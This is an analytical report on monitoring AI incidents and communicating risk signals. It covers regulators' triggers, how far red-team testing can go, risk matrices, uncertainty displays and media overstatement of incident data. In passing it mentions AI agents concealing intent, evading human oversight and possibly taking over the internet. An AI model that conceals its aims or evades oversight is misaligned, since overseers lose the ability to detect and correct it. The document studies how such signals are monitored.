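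For such risks, the first recorded incident may be the catastrophe itself, and smaller incidents that should serve as warnings may be discovered late. The earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions happened in April, but the company didn't find it until July. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

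Tests can give earlier evidence, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts will pass 1,000 tests in a row about 90% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To approve the release, the regulator would need at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The second number is out of reach of current practice, according to the paper.

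Another reason to act early is that some damage can't be undone. Nobody can recall leaked model weights, for example, whereas a developer can resume a paused release. Gomez and colleagues therefore start from the worst estimate of permanent damage consistent with the first reports, and lower it as evidence comes in. They draw on economists who showed that keeping options open is valuable in itself when the consequences are uncertain. But almost any incident has an alarming worst case, so this approach will produce many false alarms, which are acceptable if they lead to a call between two governments but not if they lead to a ban.

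The opposing worry is that someone can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough loss. The rule is only as reliable as the probability put into it, which for catastrophes is largely a judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face break-in as a major reason to slow AI development and warned that, without sufficient safeguards, a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report found only early signs of the relevant capabilities, below the levels that could enable a loss of control. The safety report predates the summer's incidents, so it doesn't refute Amodei, but three contained break-ins don't establish his timetable either.

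Overreaction also does damage. If a regulator withdraws a good diagnostic tool because of a false alarm, some patients may die, and that is as irreversible as any harm from AI. False alarms also make people less willing to respond. In the example with the $50 million precaution, responding to about 600 false alarms for each real one would cost some $30 billion, less than the $100 billion saved. But the precaution would have to work as well on the 600th alarm as on the first, and by then many officials would have stopped taking alarms seriously.

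### Fixed triggers or expert judgement?

People choose a fixed trigger before they know whose product it will affect, which makes it harder for a company to argue against applying it later. A fixed trigger also allows a quick response. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how several thresholds can trigger different measures, such as further evaluations, notifying the board, or notifying a regulator who may block a release. This fits the cost-loss rule well if the less burdensome measures have the lower thresholds.

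A fixed trigger covers only what its designers thought of, and it works badly if they worded it vaguely. Applying "strategic concealment" as a trigger, for example, requires someone to judge what an agent was trying to do. A Eurasia Review op-ed contains a proposal for a more testable criterion for military systems: control has failed if the people responsible can't stop an unauthorized action within the time the mission requires. Operators can check that in a drill without proving what the system intended.

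Experts can recognize a danger that no rule anticipated, and can recognize when an alarm has an innocent cause. The European Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of AI models evading human oversight. But experts disagree widely about loss of control, as The Irish Times notes, so the advice may depend on whom the Commission hires. Experts may also warn too late. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* presents a model in which analysts have an incentive to delay a warning because their superiors prefer not to commit until they must.

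It is probably best to let fixed triggers start small, reversible steps automatically and to leave recalls and bans to people, whether individual officials or the expert panels proposed for declaring a risk's phase. Immediate threats, such as stolen model weights, are an exception, because the thief could copy the files before a panel meets.

Experts who overrule a trigger should have to explain why. IST explained why the summer's incidents met the criteria for Level 2, but not why it didn't place AISI's incident at Level 4, even though that single case showed three indicators.

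## How should risk signals be displayed?

Officials who decide whether to act on a signal rarely read the incident records behind it. They see a chart, a coloured grid or one sentence in a briefing, so a poor display can waste careful work at every earlier stage.

### What do users ask for?

Mengesha and colleagues followed their 42 interviews with a questionnaire. Of the 44 people who answered, 29 had also been interviewed. About 95% said they would use results on a dashboard if they could trust them. The paper also reports that 80% would apply the methods themselves, but that figure is the share who said they would have time, after learning that one monitoring question takes one to two hours.

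To trust a dashboard, they would need a reproducible method, clear rules about which incidents count, an open account of reporting bias and missing data, and consistency over time. Apart from the project's own aims, they most often asked for more incident data that they could filter and sort.

These answers are better evidence of what to build than of how many people would use it. Almost anyone would use results they trusted, and people who agree to discuss incident monitoring probably care about it more than their colleagues. Eighteen of the 44 interviewees worked in finance or consulting, only four in government and none in healthcare. Some had little use for incident trends, for instance because they test models before release.

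Users also want different things from the same chart. Government interviewees said that even a lower bound on the number of incidents would help their risk assessments. Campaigners wanted evidence of rising harm to make their case more persuasive, which gives them a reason to pick the most alarming view.

The survey's own results show how easily a display can confuse readers. According to the paper, knowing which risks are growing was one of the hardest tasks for respondents, but in its table 23 of the 44 answers are on the side of the scale labelled "easy" and only 13 are on the side labelled "hard". The labels may be reversed, but readers can't tell whether they are.

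### The MIT tracker's views

The MIT AI Incident Tracker offers several views of AIID's records, and each allows a different mistake.

| View | What a reader may wrongly conclude | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | The latest years are complete | Print the date of the data and shade unfinished periods |
| Each risk's share of incidents | A falling share means fewer incidents | Show the number next to the share |
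| Incidents per type of harm | The bars add up to the total | Print the number of separate incidents |
| Severity for one type of harm | Every "negligible" incident did a little harm of that type | Separate "none reported" from "trivial" |
| Highest severity in any category | A higher figure than in an old copy of the chart means worse harm | Print the version of the scale |
| Single incident | The possible causes are an investigator's findings | Mark them as a model's suggestions and link to the evidence |

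The easiest mistake to make is to read a fall in a risk's share of incidents as a fall in the number of incidents. AIID's totals were 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, so a risk whose share fell from 25% to 20% would have gone from 58 incidents to 72, an increase of about a quarter. Yet most of the "insights" that MIT lists with its timeline are about proportions.

The label "negligible" can mislead just as badly. Suppose 10 of 100 incidents caused physical harm, 2 of them trivial and 8 serious. The tracker's scale would put the 2 trivial incidents under "negligible" along with the 90 that caused no physical harm. AI would then seem to do little physical damage, even though 80% of the incidents that hurt anyone were serious.

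In the view of the highest severity, adding categories of harm can raise an incident's score but never lower it. A copy of the incident view from June 2026 has 10 categories, and the tracker now has 13. Rating errors add to the effect. If each rating of a harmless incident had an independent 2% chance of wrongly being 4 or more, 18% of these incidents would get at least one such score with 10 categories and 23% with 13. MIT relabelled all the old incidents, so the current chart is consistent, but anyone who compares it with a chart saved in June may mistake the effect of the added categories for worsening harm.

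The tracker's best feature is that users can click on a chart to see the incidents behind it and check whether a surprising bar consists of real events. MIT advises readers to treat trends as indicative, but prints this advice below the chart, after the insights, so anyone who copies the chart into a presentation will probably leave it out. The chart image should include a short version of the advice.

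The OECD's monitor marks machine-written summaries as AI-generated and shows why its model chose each label. MIT could do both. The OECD's monitor still needs a way to mark composite records, such as *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), a single record that mentions both $893 million in American losses and £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain.

### Why a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

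Many organizations display their risks on a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can put a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and the grid has two rows and two columns, divided at 0.5:

| Risk | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm | Position on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
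| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Lowest cell |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | Middle cell |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | Lowest cell |

A's expected harm is more than twice B's, but the grid ranks A lower. It also puts A in the same cell as C, although A's expected harm is about 80 times C's. An official who especially fears large harms might choose to rank B above A, but the grid does so whatever the official's priorities are.

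On this grid, a comparison of two risks is certain to be right only if one is in the lowest cell and the other is in the highest. If the risks are spread evenly over the grid, one pair in eight meets that condition. Cox gives less than 10% as an example of the share of pairs that typical matrices can compare correctly and unambiguously.

The matrix performs worst when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is quite common and that a random ranking can then beat the matrix. Suppose every risk's probability and harm add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability and harm of 0.375 each has an expected harm of 0.14 and falls in the lowest cell. A risk with a probability of 0.10 and a harm of 0.65 has an expected harm of 0.065 but falls in a middle cell. Every risk in a middle cell has a lower expected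 harm than every risk in the lowest cell, so the matrix gets all these comparisons wrong, while random guessing would get about half right. A matrix that covers both everyday chatbot errors and rare catastrophes could come close to this pattern.

Defenders of the matrix don't claim that it is precise. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that it can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use it, but values it as a concise basis for discussion. He also objects that the matrix Cox examined had poorly defined scales. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* describes the preferred practice as using the colours to inform decisions rather than treating them as clear-cut rules.

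Better definitions would help raters agree, but they can't fix the ranking of A and B, because those values are already exact. The error comes from dividing a continuous scale into two levels. Adding more cells reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If each level on both axes covers a fivefold range, two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of up to 25. A matrix is therefore acceptable for starting a discussion, but its colours should not determine a budget.

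Where estimates exist, it is better to plot them on continuous axes with their uncertainty. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, healthcare professionals assessed the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a method that shows uncertainty as an interval in both directions. Their answers differed systematically between the two methods, especially on probability, but that alone doesn't establish which answers were better. Mengesha and colleagues' grid of four trajectories also doesn't show how close a case is to a border, so the probabilities they publish for each trajectory should appear on the grid.

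### What experiments show about readers

How designers label a risk matrix may matter more than whether they use one. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized experiments in which 2,699 people in Britain answered questions about invented flood risks. In the first, people who saw an ordinary matrix did not compare risks significantly better than people who read a short paragraph of text. In the second, each step on the matrix's scales meant a fivefold increase, and all participants were told this. Those who saw the levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4 correct answers out of 18, while those who saw 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.6.

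The gain remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer just by reading the new labels. Plain text with the new labels and a separate key did as well as either kind of matrix with the same labels and key. People with the new labels still got about 40% of the comparisons wrong.

AI risk charts could use such labels for likelihood, if someone has estimated it, but not for MIT's severity scores, which are only ordinal.

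**Colour.** Studies summarized in a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that researched risk communication, found that people preferred changes that moved a risk into a differently coloured cell. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. Fading an AI risk to show uncertainty might also lead readers to think the risk is small. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when the map used transparency to show levels of risk.

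In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as British unemployment. One group saw the number alone, a second saw it with a range, and a third saw it with a statement that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

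This is a good reason to publish ranges, but the trust may be undeserved. A range for unemployment reflects known sampling error, while a range for harmful chatbot conversations may rest on an analyst's guess about how wrong the inputs are. In a second experiment, halving or doubling the range had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. A chart should therefore include an explanation of what a wide range means, for example that the harm rate may have gone up or down.

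Risk signals should be displayed as ranges even though ranges lower some readers' trust, because the extra trust in a single figure would come from hiding the uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

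Adding a confidence label to a range can also affect decisions. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research in which people became more risk-averse when shown both kinds of uncertainty. A regulator who sees "low confidence" next to a range may become more cautious instead of ignoring the signal.

A *quantile dot plot* shows probabilities as frequencies, using dots that a reader can count. A plot of the change in the rate of bad chatbot responses about self-harm could use 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance. A calculation from the uncertainty factors that Mengesha and colleagues chose puts about 16 dots at a lower rate, 3 at a higher rate and 1 near no change. Their published weights, which include an adjustment for uncertainty about direction, would give 12 dots to Mitigating, 6 to Unclassifiable and 2 to Escalating. Such displays make uncertainty more noticeable, but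 *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites the argument that people who read probabilities accurately may still make poor decisions.

Frequencies in words are harder to compare when their denominators differ, so Sutherland and colleagues switched from "1 in X" to a fixed "per 500". *UncertaintyVis* (2026) tested charts made from verbal statements of uncertainty. One participant preferred "20%" to "one in ten", apparently without noticing that the two numbers differ. Most participants liked the charts, but the reductions in mental effort were not statistically significant. Because readers can like a chart without understanding it, publishers should test their charts with questions that have right answers, such as whether harm per conversation rose or fell.

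### How a blog heading became a study

On 2 February 2026, the AIID editor Daniel Atherton published a post with a heading that called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". The post reviewed 108 records that the database had added over the previous three months. Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds", as Abraham and colleagues recount.

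The post, Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, comments on new database entries. It describes impersonation scams as the largest and most repetitive theme, but gives no total, rate or comparison with an earlier period. It says clearly that some incidents are old, including one from 2020. The word "industrial" also comes from the post, which calls deepfakes the front end of an "industrial fraud stack". The newspaper therefore had a basis for its claim, but "study finds" suggests that someone had measured the trend, and nobody had.

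Other outlets repeated the upgrade. TechCentral.ie published *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) on 9 February. The trade newsletter Fraud Intelligence attributed the phrase to AIID's "latest report" in *Deepfake-enabled fraud is now "default business model", finds AI incident logger* (2026).

Deepfake fraud may well operate on an industrial scale, but a batch of new records can't show it, because the share of fraud in the batch depends on where editors look. In the next roundup, in May, Atherton explained that he had been searching news from Southeastern Europe for missed incidents. Of the 109 records in that batch, 22 were scams involving synthetic media, and several of those dated from 2023 or 2024.

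Journalists can pass on caveats when they are given them. Two weeks before the February post, Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reported AIID's rising counts. It included Atherton's explanation that the rise partly reflects more media scrutiny, and noted that MIT's classification tool had not yet been fully validated.

A safer heading for the February post would have been "Impersonation scams are the largest theme among 108 newly added records". It is duller, but a newspaper could copy it without making a claim about all fraud.

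### What must travel with a signal

People will copy a chart or a sentence without the page around it, so the facts needed to interpret it have to be in the part they copy. For the estimate of chatbots and self-harm, they would be:

| Item | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An estimate based mainly on OpenAI's figures about its own models | Taking it for an independent measurement |
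| Denominator | Conversations in which Americans raised suicidal thoughts or self-harm: about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025 | Confusing more use with more danger |
| Date | 2024 compared with 2025 | Applying it to newer models |
| Confidence | Medium; the paper's uncertainty factors imply an 82% chance that the harm rate fell by more than 5% | Treating the estimate as exact |
| What would change it | An independent test showing that ChatGPT improved much less than OpenAI reported | Treating the question as settled |

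A newspaper might print only one sentence, which could be: "Chatbots gave Americans an estimated 4 million bad responses about suicide or self-harm in 2025, up from 2.4 million, but the share of such conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, based largely on OpenAI's own data." That is long for a headline, but leaving out either trend would mislead people.

The last item in the table takes the most work because someone has to find out which assumption the conclusion depends on. Data from other chatbots, the obvious gap in this example, could greatly change the estimate of total harm but could hardly show that the rate had risen. If ChatGPT handled 60% of these conversations and a third of those went badly, the overall rate would only be back at 60% even if every conversation on every other chatbot had gone badly. A regulator who doubts the improvement should therefore start by testing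 ChatGPT.
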